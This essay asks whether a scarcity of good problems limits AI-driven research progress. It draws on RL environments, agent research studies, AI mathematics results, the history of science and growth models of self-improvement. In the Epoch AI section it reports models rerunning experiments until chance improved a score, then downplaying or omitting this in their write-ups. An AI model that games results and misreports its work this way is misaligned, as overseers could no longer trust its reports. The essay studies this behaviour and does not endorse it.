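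### What spending says about scarcity

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026. The figures come from different companies, and OpenAI's covers much more than RL, but companies clearly spend far more on compute than on tasks.

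Spending much less on tasks than on compute doesn't mean that tasks are plentiful. A factory may spend twenty times as much on steel as on bolts and still have to stop when it runs out of bolts. The share of spending would be a better guide if companies could buy as many good tasks as they wanted at a steady price. They would then move money between tasks and compute until an extra dollar on either brought the same progress, and each input's share of spending would roughly reflect the elasticity of progress with respect to that input. According to the interviews, companies can buy more tasks much more easily than they can buy more good ones.

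High spending on tasks wouldn't prove a shortage either. Companies pay more for exclusive rights to a task, for example, partly to keep it from competitors. Spending on tasks also overlaps with spending on compute, because a company that generates tasks with models uses compute to do so.

According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for its flagship models from o1 to the GPT-5 series, and 18 months of gains came from additional training, mainly RL on more compute. That RL also needed a steady stream of new tasks. Since compute and the supply of tasks both grew, we can't tell how much progress OpenAI would have made by increasing only one.

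### Environments built by models

If models could build good environments cheaply, AI companies could relieve the shortage of tasks by using more compute. This automation is furthest along in programming. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated system that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from public software projects. A language model worked out how to install each project, and the system then ran the project's tests. It kept a change only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards, and no other test broke. After all the filters, 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5% of the proposed changes. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, to train its V3.2 model.

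Another system, SWE-smith, adds bugs to working software and keeps those that make a previously passing test fail. This can produce hundreds of repair tasks from one project. Each task must be solvable because the software worked before, just as Alice's tasks were possible because she had already done them. Breaking a program is often easier than repairing it, so a model may be able to create tasks that it can't yet solve. However, the tasks are less varied than their number suggests if the inserted bugs resemble one another more than real bugs do.

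*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a survey of automated environment building, covers several systems from 2026 that go beyond finding or breaking existing code. AgentWorldModel starts from short scenario descriptions and generates a database, tools for the agent, and a way to check the result. When the code fails to run, a language model reads the error and tries again. The system produced 1,000 environments, and more than 85% worked on the first attempt. Agent-World also uses a second agent to identify, after each round of training, the environments where the trained agent did worst. It then generates new tasks aimed at those weaknesses. The trained agent's scores rose from round to round.

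An environment that runs may still contain a useless task. Endless Terminals, a system that generates tasks for agents working at a computer's command line, has a leading model attempt each task 16 times and discards those it never solves. This removes about half of the tasks that had run successfully, which guards against impossible tasks but also loses some difficult ones. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees would have been glad to buy a task with a solve rate of 2%, but such a task has a 72% chance of being discarded. Losing difficult tasks does little harm when the tasks are for a weaker model, but a company training the strongest model has no stronger one with which to check which of the unsolved tasks are possible.

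How much a model gains from training tasks also depends on what it can already do. Training on Endless Terminals barely improved a small model that had not first learned from worked examples how to operate in the environment. With that preparation, the gains carried over much better to human-written tasks.

AgentWorldModel and Agent-World both report that extra environments help a lot at first, then less and less. This may be because the model being trained is small, or because the new environments exercise the same skills as the old ones. The survey also warns that a model's score on generated tasks can rise much faster than its score on human-made tests it has never trained on. These results suggest that models can already produce environments in large numbers, but useful variety is harder to automate. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel expected models to write better scoring guides in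 time, but said AI companies still mainly used ones written by people.

### Research towards a goal that people have set

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes three levels of responsibility at the company. A new engineer might fix a specified fault, a more experienced one might receive a goal and choose the method, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. According to Anthropic, Claude can now often work at the second level. Its success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

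Anthropic gives each new model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The original code left a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speedup of real training, but it is fair to compare models on the same task.

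A second project had a less obvious solution. Anthropic asked a team of agents how a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected score was what the weak supervisor could achieve itself, and the highest was what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers:

share of the gap recovered = (score achieved − low score) / (high score − low score).

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the low and high scores in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. If the low score were 60 and the high score 80, the humans would have reached about 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents also worked far longer in total than two people can in a week, and their result did not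 transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Both results are strong evidence that models can make rapid progress on a well-posed research problem. They provide less evidence about how many such problems exist, or whether a model could have chosen these problems itself.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested models' judgement during research. It looked at sessions where researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended question, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments where the researcher took an unhelpful detour. It showed various models only the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step.

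Across 129 cases, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

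Suppose these two rates, 64% and 20%, hold for Mythos Preview in general, and a share *x* of all moments are ones where the human choice could be improved. The model would win half of all comparisons when

0.64*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*) = 0.5, so *x* ≈ 0.68.

The model would therefore match the researcher only if about two-thirds of the researcher's choices could be improved. Anthropic didn't measure how many could be. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models were tested on the same moments, but it concerns the next step in an investigation that a person had already decided to pursue.

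### Does choosing the problem matter most?

Anthropic considers the objection that Claude could not drive progress without people because choosing problems is the most important part of research. It replies that AI rarely advances through great new ideas, such as the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. Anthropic also argues that even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, people could spend their time setting directions while Claude did the rest, so each person would direct far more work. Finally, it suggests that models might lack judgement for a while and then acquire it, as happened with explaining jokes.

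A crashed training run is a problem that nobody has to invent, and it has a clear test of success. Larger models fail in new ways, so using more compute creates some new research problems. But a run can finish without crashing and still be a waste of time, and somebody still has to decide what the larger model should be good at.

Anthropic reports that its employees, working with Claude, have produced far more ideas, tools and projects than they can pursue, and that human review of code has become a new bottleneck. This suggests that the company is short of methods and people for judging which ideas deserve attention.

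The second reply doesn't require progress in choosing problems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds substantial acceleration, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The third reply is a forecast based on a short trend. Anthropic acknowledges that the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more compute and data. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, and outsiders can't check most of its internal data.

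### Agents given an unpublished research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting changes in the data fed to a certain kind of model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra money for computing hardware. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

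The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors', but the agents rejected them after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other tried six approaches within the first 14 hours, gave up on all of them, and spent most of the remaining time arguing that no method of that kind would work.

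A shortage of compute doesn't explain this, since both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Neither does a complete lack of criticism, since AI reviewers raised many of the flaws that the human experts later identified, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. But we don't know how good the AI reviewers were, since they might have rejected a good paper too.

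People had supplied the research question, so the agents did not fail by choosing a bad topic. But the agents still had to set the smaller problems within it, such as which data would test an idea fairly or what to ask after the first idea failed. One of the human reviewers, David Africa, noticed that their hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as they discarded earlier ones. At this level, supplying problems is part of the ability to solve them, so a more capable model would help with both.

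The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found mostly the same failures. That model did spend its whole $3,000, but it did so in just over two days, leaving little money to test its chosen method properly.

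### When the goal is clear and the answer is new

The agents in that study had to decide what would count as a good answer. Owen and Bye (2026) removed most of that difficulty in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* In Epoch AI's test, models had to invent a training method that would score better than Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen SDPO, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

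GPT-5.6 Sol's method, which apparently reused older ones, achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups downplayed or omitted this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

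In this test the problem was well posed, human researchers had shown that it could be solved, and scoring was automatic, so the limit was the ability to solve it. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still fell short, so even a good idea was not enough. This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's project, in which agents recovered 97% of the gap. One explanation is that the strong training method had no easy improvements left, while the supervision problem still had some.

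Epoch AI's test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than those from a year ago. Fable 5 may also be a poor guide to what Anthropic can do internally, because Kirgis and colleagues report that the company deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

### Running short of test problems

The people who measure AI also need problems that are neither too easy nor impossible. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. That length has been doubling about every four months. Anthropic says that by spring 2026, Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR's earlier set of tasks was too imprecise to distinguish even models that clearly differed in ability.

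METR updated its tests in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

Longer tasks are expensive to make because METR needs to know how long people take to do them. If task length doubles every four months, the human time needed to attempt each task once grows eightfold in a year. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 when one set of difficult science questions cost about $100,000. Training can avoid part of this expense, since a grader can mark a task that no person has timed or even solved.

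One of METR's new tests asked models to design evaluations of AI. This comes close to directly testing whether models can supply good problems, because a good evaluation needs a worthwhile task and a sound way to mark it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The best recent models were still "borderline above the bar", which apparently did not require a design to be one METR would use. Models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

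Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that depends on judgement. Similarly, OpenAI found that its models did less well on real tasks from employees than on METR's original, easily marked tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

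AI got better at designing evaluations over the year, which is a reason to doubt that people will keep this advantage for long. It is hard to say how fast the gap is closing, because METR has to rely on its own staff's opinions of the designs. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

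## Finding and solving problems in the history of science

People have long disagreed about whether good scientific questions are harder to find than their answers. Centuries of scientific work provide evidence, but nobody has held the supply of questions fixed while varying the effort spent on them. AI's solutions to famous open problems in 2026 add a new kind of evidence.

### The case that the question is the hard part

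In *The Evolution of Physics* (1938), Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote that formulating a problem is "often more essential than its solution", because solving it may take only mathematical or experimental skill. Their example was the speed of light. In 1638 Galileo suggested measuring it with two people who uncover lanterns some distance apart, but light is far too fast for that. Ole Rømer found the first good evidence of a finite speed in 1676, from delays in the eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons, and Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed on the ground in 1849. The example also counts against their claim, since Galileo posed the question clearly but it took another 211 years to build a good enough apparatus.

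David Hilbert told a congress of mathematicians in Paris in 1900 that a field with plenty of problems is alive, and that "a lack of problems foreshadows extinction". Hilbert wanted problems hard enough to be tempting but not out of reach, much like the window of difficulty for training problems. The published list had 23. Max Dehn solved one almost at once, while work on others took decades and changed mathematics. The tenth problem asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Proving that no such procedure exists required an exact definition of a procedure, which Alan Turing and others provided in the 1930s. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970.

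Hilbert's fame makes the influence of his list of problems hard to interpret, because mathematicians might have worked hard on almost anything he recommended. Several of the problems were also already well known. The list shows that well-chosen problems can direct a field's effort, but not that mathematicians would have missed these problems without it.

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) argues that most scientists get their questions from a paradigm, a shared body of theory and model solutions within which a field works for long periods. The paradigm supplies puzzles that scientists can expect to have answers. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, gave astronomers more than a century of work on the orbits of moons, planets and comets. Kuhn contrasted such puzzles with problems such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, which matter more but may have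 no solution.

If Kuhn is right, good problems are scarce mainly between paradigms. Within a paradigm, well-posed problems are plentiful, and progress depends mostly on skill and effort. Trouble starts when scientists can't solve an important puzzle within the paradigm. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit differed slightly from Newton's predictions before Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the difference in 1915. That theory also raised new puzzles.

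### An experiment with art students

Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried to measure problem finding directly in *The Creative Vision* (1976). They brought 31 male art students in Chicago, one at a time, into a room with 27 objects on a table. Each student chose some of the objects, arranged them on a second table and drew them. The researchers recorded how many objects the student handled, how closely the student examined them, how unusual the choices were and how late in the session the final structure of the drawing appeared. Some students picked a few things quickly and spent the session drawing them. Others kept handling objects and changing the drawing, as if they were still looking for the problem.

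Art experts then rated the drawings. Students who had explored more tended to get higher ratings for originality. About seven years later, Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi traced the former students, some of whom had given up art, and found that those who had explored more tended to be more successful artists.

This is one of the few studies that followed problem finders over time, but its evidence is weak. With 31 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the link with later success was modest. The link may also reflect dedication, if more dedicated students both explored more and stayed in art longer. Finally, a drawing has no test of success, so it is hard to separate finding the problem from solving it.

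### Simultaneous discovery

Different people have often made the same discovery independently, which should be rare if questions were the scarce part of science. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264 such "multiples" and argued that they are the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries credited to one person only look unique because rivals dropped their work when they heard about the discovery.

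Multiples don't prove that a discovery was inevitable. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared science to a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples. The chance that exactly *k* people reach for a particular apple is about

1 / (*e* × *k*!), where *e* ≈ 2.718.

| People making the same discovery | Expected by chance, per 1,000 apples | Merton's cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
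| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

The model fits closely for small groups of discoverers, so most multiples could be coincidences among many people working on the same problems. In this model nobody reaches for 368 of the apples, so many ripe discoveries go unmade. But chance alone produces far too few cases with six or more discoverers, so some problems must have been obvious to many people at once.

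Even then, the discoverers often shared a question that someone else had posed. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both predicted Neptune's position in the 1840s because astronomers already knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated orbit. Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out questions that nobody thought to ask, so we can't use them to estimate how many such questions there were.

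### Problems that waited for tools, and tools that brought problems

Some questions were famous for centuries before anyone could answer them. If Earth moves round the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones. Astronomers looked for this shift for nearly 300 years after Copernicus, but it is less than 1/3,600 of a degree even for the nearest star. Friedrich Bessel published a convincing measurement in 1838, once instruments were good enough, and two other astronomers published theirs at about the same time. Fermat's Last Theorem dates from the 1630s, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with mathematics that Fermat did not have.

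New instruments also led scientists to questions that nobody had asked. In 1610 Galileo saw four moons of Jupiter through a telescope, though he had not been looking for them. In the 1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson tried to get rid of a faint hiss in a radio antenna and later learned that it came from radiation left over from the early universe. These cases support Yudkowsky's expectation that greater ability can bring more problems within reach than it uses up. An AI system would get the same benefit from better instruments, but not necessarily from more computing time on old data.

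### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb put numbers on this kind of progress in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They start from a simple equation:

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, about 35% a year, stayed roughly constant from the early 1970s, but by 2014 sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers, after adjusting for wages. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. This is a decline of nearly 7% a year, which halves research productivity every ten years.

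The chip industry had a clear target, anyone could measure success, and extra effort kept producing progress for over 40 years. This suggests that the limit was optimization power, so Bloom and colleagues' findings support that side of the dispute more than the other. But they also show a single line of research becoming steadily harder to advance, as in the solitaire version of Go, though much more slowly. New lines might offer easier gains, and if they appeared often enough, research productivity across the whole economy should hold up. Yet Bloom and colleagues estimate that it has fallen by a factor of about 41 in the US since the 1930s. We can't tell from these figures whether good new directions are scarce or whether people exploit them quickly once they appear.

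### Old stocks of questions in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859 and later included in Hilbert's eighth problem, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spaced. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude on 20 November 2026 and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community verified the proof. It also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

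The question had been open for 167 years, so finding it was never the difficulty. Humans still set some of the problems within the proof. Alpöge recalls steering the work towards combining two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, before Claude went far ahead.

Other collections have shrunk quickly too. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (October 2026) reports that Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. This supply can run out because nobody can create new historical ciphers.

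Mathematics has a much larger stock of problems. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and in October released 722 papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The model got no result on more than 90% of the 4,000 problems, so progress on most of them was still limited by the ability to solve them.

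The successes were cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that ChatGPT Pro thought for about three hours per result on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $0.4 million and $4 million. Preparing problems whose answers a computer can check, however, takes a lot of expert work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collects such problems, each with its own checking program, and its main cost is paying the mathematicians who write the problems.

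One small collection comes close to a controlled test. Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, assembled 29 open problems in a branch of algebra where mathematicians find polynomials whose coefficients seem to count something, and want to know what. A solved example involves the polynomial

1 + 2*q* + *q*² + *q*³.

The polynomial's coefficients count the five staircase paths that cross a 3-by-3 grid without dropping below the diagonal, grouped by the number of whole squares between the path and the diagonal. One path has no such squares, two have one, one has two, and one has three. In an open problem, mathematicians have the polynomials and must find the rule, which has to work for grids of every size.

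The publicly available GPT-6 Astra solved none of the problems when given two hours for each. OpenAI's internal models then proposed solutions to 21 of the same problems, and Cainelli and colleagues consider 10 of these solutions genuine. The gain therefore came from a stronger solver, its software and probably more compute.

Even here, marking the answers took judgement. A program could reproduce the polynomial above by sorting the five paths arbitrarily into groups of one, two, one and one, which would explain nothing. Cainelli and colleagues found no formal rule that separates this sort of cheating from a real explanation, though mathematicians can recognize it. At least four of the 21 proposals relied on cheating.

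AI companies choose which successes to announce, so their announcements are weaker evidence than the project that *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems they had solved but never published. For seven of them, at least one of four AI systems, using models publicly available in May, gave an essentially publishable answer, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

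### Solving as a proxy for understanding

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies using open problems as a benchmark. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sign that mathematicians had found new ideas, which others then studied, simplified and taught. The medallists warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground". They also point out that years of work on problems taught people to formulate new ones.

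Tao's essay explains how the proxy fails. A proof contributes to mathematics in five stages: it is found, checked, explained, absorbed by other mathematicians, and worked into the standard theory. AI speeds up the first two stages much more than the rest. Tao expects mathematics to move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", with unread proofs piling up.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, did not sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), the objection is that some mathematicians, Gowers included, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end. But Gowers agrees that failed attempts teach a lot, and gives an example from the age of about 11. While trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, the young Gowers took the differences between successive cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), then the differences between those, and so on:

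7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

The last row is constant, and for *n*th powers the constant is always *n*! = 1 × 2 × … × *n*. Gowers made no progress on Fermat's Last Theorem, but he had discovered a general pattern. He would have had less reason to look if a machine had already proved the theorem.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. He argued that mathematicians already accept arguments too long for any one person to absorb, and that groups of them could learn to interpret AI's proofs in the same way. This seems right about accepting results, but the medallists' worry about fertile ground is harder to answer because it concerns where the next questions will come from.

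### Do solved problems breed new ones?

An example from human mathematics supports the medallists' view. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston recalled proving major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years people were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it, because they thought Thurston would leave little to solve. Thurston believed that many good questions remained but that his papers had been hard for others to learn from. In later work in another field, he put more effort into explaining the ideas and building a shared background, and that field grew. The growth of a field depended less on the number of theorems proved than on whether other people could use the ideas to ask new questions.

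There are signs that AI's solutions can also lead to new work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the disproof gave combinatorics researchers deep results from number theory to use as tools. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, reports that the disproof had already inspired further work.

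The October results may do the same on a larger scale. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the 372 sets of results if they came to understand them. The mathematician Roman Sauer found a favourite technique in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). A connection like that suggests where to try the technique next.

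But AI can also use up the new questions quickly. One of the October papers proved that the function in the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Four other papers in the release cited it, and Leech and colleagues found a follow-up within days. An obvious next question was whether anyone could lower the 7/8 bound. A proof of the full hypothesis answered that 45 days later by showing that all the relevant zeros have real part exactly 1/2.

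In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, the key quantity is how many good new problems each solved problem leads to. Nobody has measured this for AI's results, and a few months is too short to judge, since it took decades to see what some of Hilbert's problems would lead to.

### Conjectures made by AI

AI systems could also supply mathematics with new questions directly. Lenat tried this in the 1970s with his program AM, and *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) traces this work through two later programs, Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti and Simon Colton's HR. All three programs scored ideas with hand-written measures of interest.

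Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti proposed inequalities about graphs, which are networks of points and links. A later version kept a new upper bound on a quantity only if the bound held for every graph in its collection and was tighter than all its earlier bounds for at least one graph. If the tightest earlier bounds for three graphs were 5, 8 and 6, a new bound that gave 7, 7 and 9 would be kept because it improves on the second. This rule guarantees that each conjecture adds something to the earlier ones, and mathematicians wrote papers settling many of Graffiti's conjectures. However, Fajtlowicz had chosen the quantities, and the rule doesn't test whether they are worth studying.

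Later systems learned patterns from data. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot from several others, then checked which of those the network relied on. Mathematicians turned the pattern into a conjecture, found counterexamples to their first version, and proved a corrected one. *PatternMiner* (2026) automates more of that process. A language model designs the experiments, trains small models on narrow mathematical tasks, and interprets what they learned. It then forms a conjecture, searches for counterexamples with mathematical software, and can attempt a proof. The paper presents this as a response to "conjecture scarcity", which it predicts will matter more as proofs become abundant.

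A program can easily write valid Lean conjectures in bulk, but choosing which ones are worth proving is much harder to automate. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) notes that existing systems look for mathematical objects or valid statements and don't directly optimize for taste in problems. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) uses a demanding standard for success, the Birch test. Among other things, it requires that an AI make the discovery without human intervention, which the knot result would fail.

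Leading mathematicians see a gap here too. The summary of a September interview (Li and Litt 2026, *Daniel Litt*) lists identifying the right questions and building theories among the things models still struggle with, despite their success at solving problems. That assessment predates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people said similar things about models' ability to solve problems not long ago.

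Abundant proofs could make it easier to train a system to pose conjectures. If a solver can settle most conjectures in a few hours, the proposer quickly gets feedback on which are false, trivial or too hard, but feedback on which are important takes much longer. Mathematicians came to value the Riemann hypothesis partly because, over many decades, they found many other theorems that would follow from it.

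## How a limit on problems would change the speed of AI progress

Extra optimization power speeds up AI progress less if good problems are scarce. How much less depends on how well optimization power can make up for a shortage of them, and on whether more capable AI systems also supply new good problems.

### A model with two inputs

Let *O* be optimization power and *Q* the supply of good problems, with both set to 1 today. Suppose that

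progress = (0.5 *O*^ρ + 0.5 *Q*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number. The further ρ is below zero, the less one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists often use formulas like this for labour and machinery. Here it is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *Q* or ρ, and the equal weights are an assumption.

When ρ is −1, the formula describes a researcher who has to find a problem and then solve it. Suppose each step takes five weeks. If AI makes the solving ten times faster, the project takes five and a half weeks instead of ten, so progress is 1.8 times faster. Even a solver that worked instantly would only double the speed.

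| Change | ρ close to 0 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *O* rises tenfold, *Q* stays fixed | 3.2 times faster | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| *O* rises without limit, *Q* stays fixed | No ceiling | 2 | 1.2 |
| *O* rises tenfold, *Q* rises as the square root of *O* | 5.6 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| *O* and *Q* both rise tenfold | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In this table, growth in the problem supply matters more than the value of ρ. Progress is faster with ρ at −4 and a slowly growing supply (3.8) than with ρ close to 0 and a fixed supply (3.2).

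A bottleneck can also appear where there was none before. At the start, a 1% increase in either optimization power (*O*) or the supply of good problems (*Q*) raises progress by 0.5%. If *O* then rises tenfold while *Q* stays fixed, with ρ at −1, another 1% of *O* raises progress by only 0.09%, while 1% more *Q* raises it by 0.91%.

Experiments with language models give some hints about the real values. In Sundaram and colleagues' experiment, suitable exercises helped a small model much more than extra attempts at its hard problems did, so compute was a poor substitute for problems. But another copy of the model had used a lot of compute to write those exercises, so optimization power had also increased *Q*. The supply of problems that AI companies buy from human experts is likely to grow more slowly.

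### When progress feeds back on itself

So far *O* has risen for some outside reason, such as a company buying more chips. In self-improvement, a more capable system also does more of the research. If *A* is capability, a simple equation for this is

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*m*

The left side is the speed at which capability rises, *c* is a constant, and *m* measures how strongly capability feeds back on that speed. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1 − *m*) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next ones take:

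| | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Long-run result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *m* = 0.5 | 17 months | 24 | 34 | Growth continues, but doublings take longer and longer |
| *m* = 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| *m* = 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 | 4.2 | Infinite capability after 41 months |

Capability can't become infinite, so if *m* is above 1, some limit that the equation leaves out would eventually slow its growth. The value of *m* depends on how one measures capability. A quantity that doubles every year rises by the same amount each year on a logarithmic scale, so values of *m* are comparable only when they use the same scale.

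A shortage of problems lowers *m*. Suppose the speed of progress follows the two-input model and optimization power grows as *A*^1.5, which on its own would produce an explosion. If ρ is close to 0, *m* is the average of the two inputs' exponents. A fixed supply of problems has an exponent of 0, so *m* falls to 0.75 and there is no explosion. If the supply grows as the square root of capability, its exponent is 0.5 and *m* is 1.

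If ρ is negative, the input that grows more slowly eventually determines the rate of progress. If the supply of problems is fixed, *m* then falls to 0, and capability rises by the same amount each year however strong the solver becomes. An explosion would require the supply of problems to grow faster than capability.

### Returns to research on software

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) considers an AI system that can do all of AI research on a fixed amount of hardware. Better software lets the same hardware do more research, but researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

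We can compare these two effects with a single number:

*r* = doublings of software efficiency / doublings of research effort

If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency adds more research capacity than the next doubling requires, so progress speeds up. To connect this with the feedback equation, let *E* be the total research effort so far, so that *A* = *E*^*r*. If AI does all the research, new effort arrives at a rate proportional to *A*. The speed of progress is then proportional to *A*^(2 − 1/*r*), which gives

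*m* = 2 − 1/*r*.

With *r* = 1, *m* is also 1 and growth is exponential. With *r* = 2, *m* is 1.5, and with *r* = 0.5, *m* is 0.

Eth and Davidson found that software had probably improved faster than the number of human researchers had grown. They conclude that the first systems that can fully automate AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months. Falling research productivity doesn't rule this out. In Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips, research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times.

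Forethought discusses two obstacles at length, and both concern optimization power. A fixed amount of hardware limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation of models may take months. Forethought suggests getting around these obstacles by making experiments and training runs more efficient, as researchers have done in the past.

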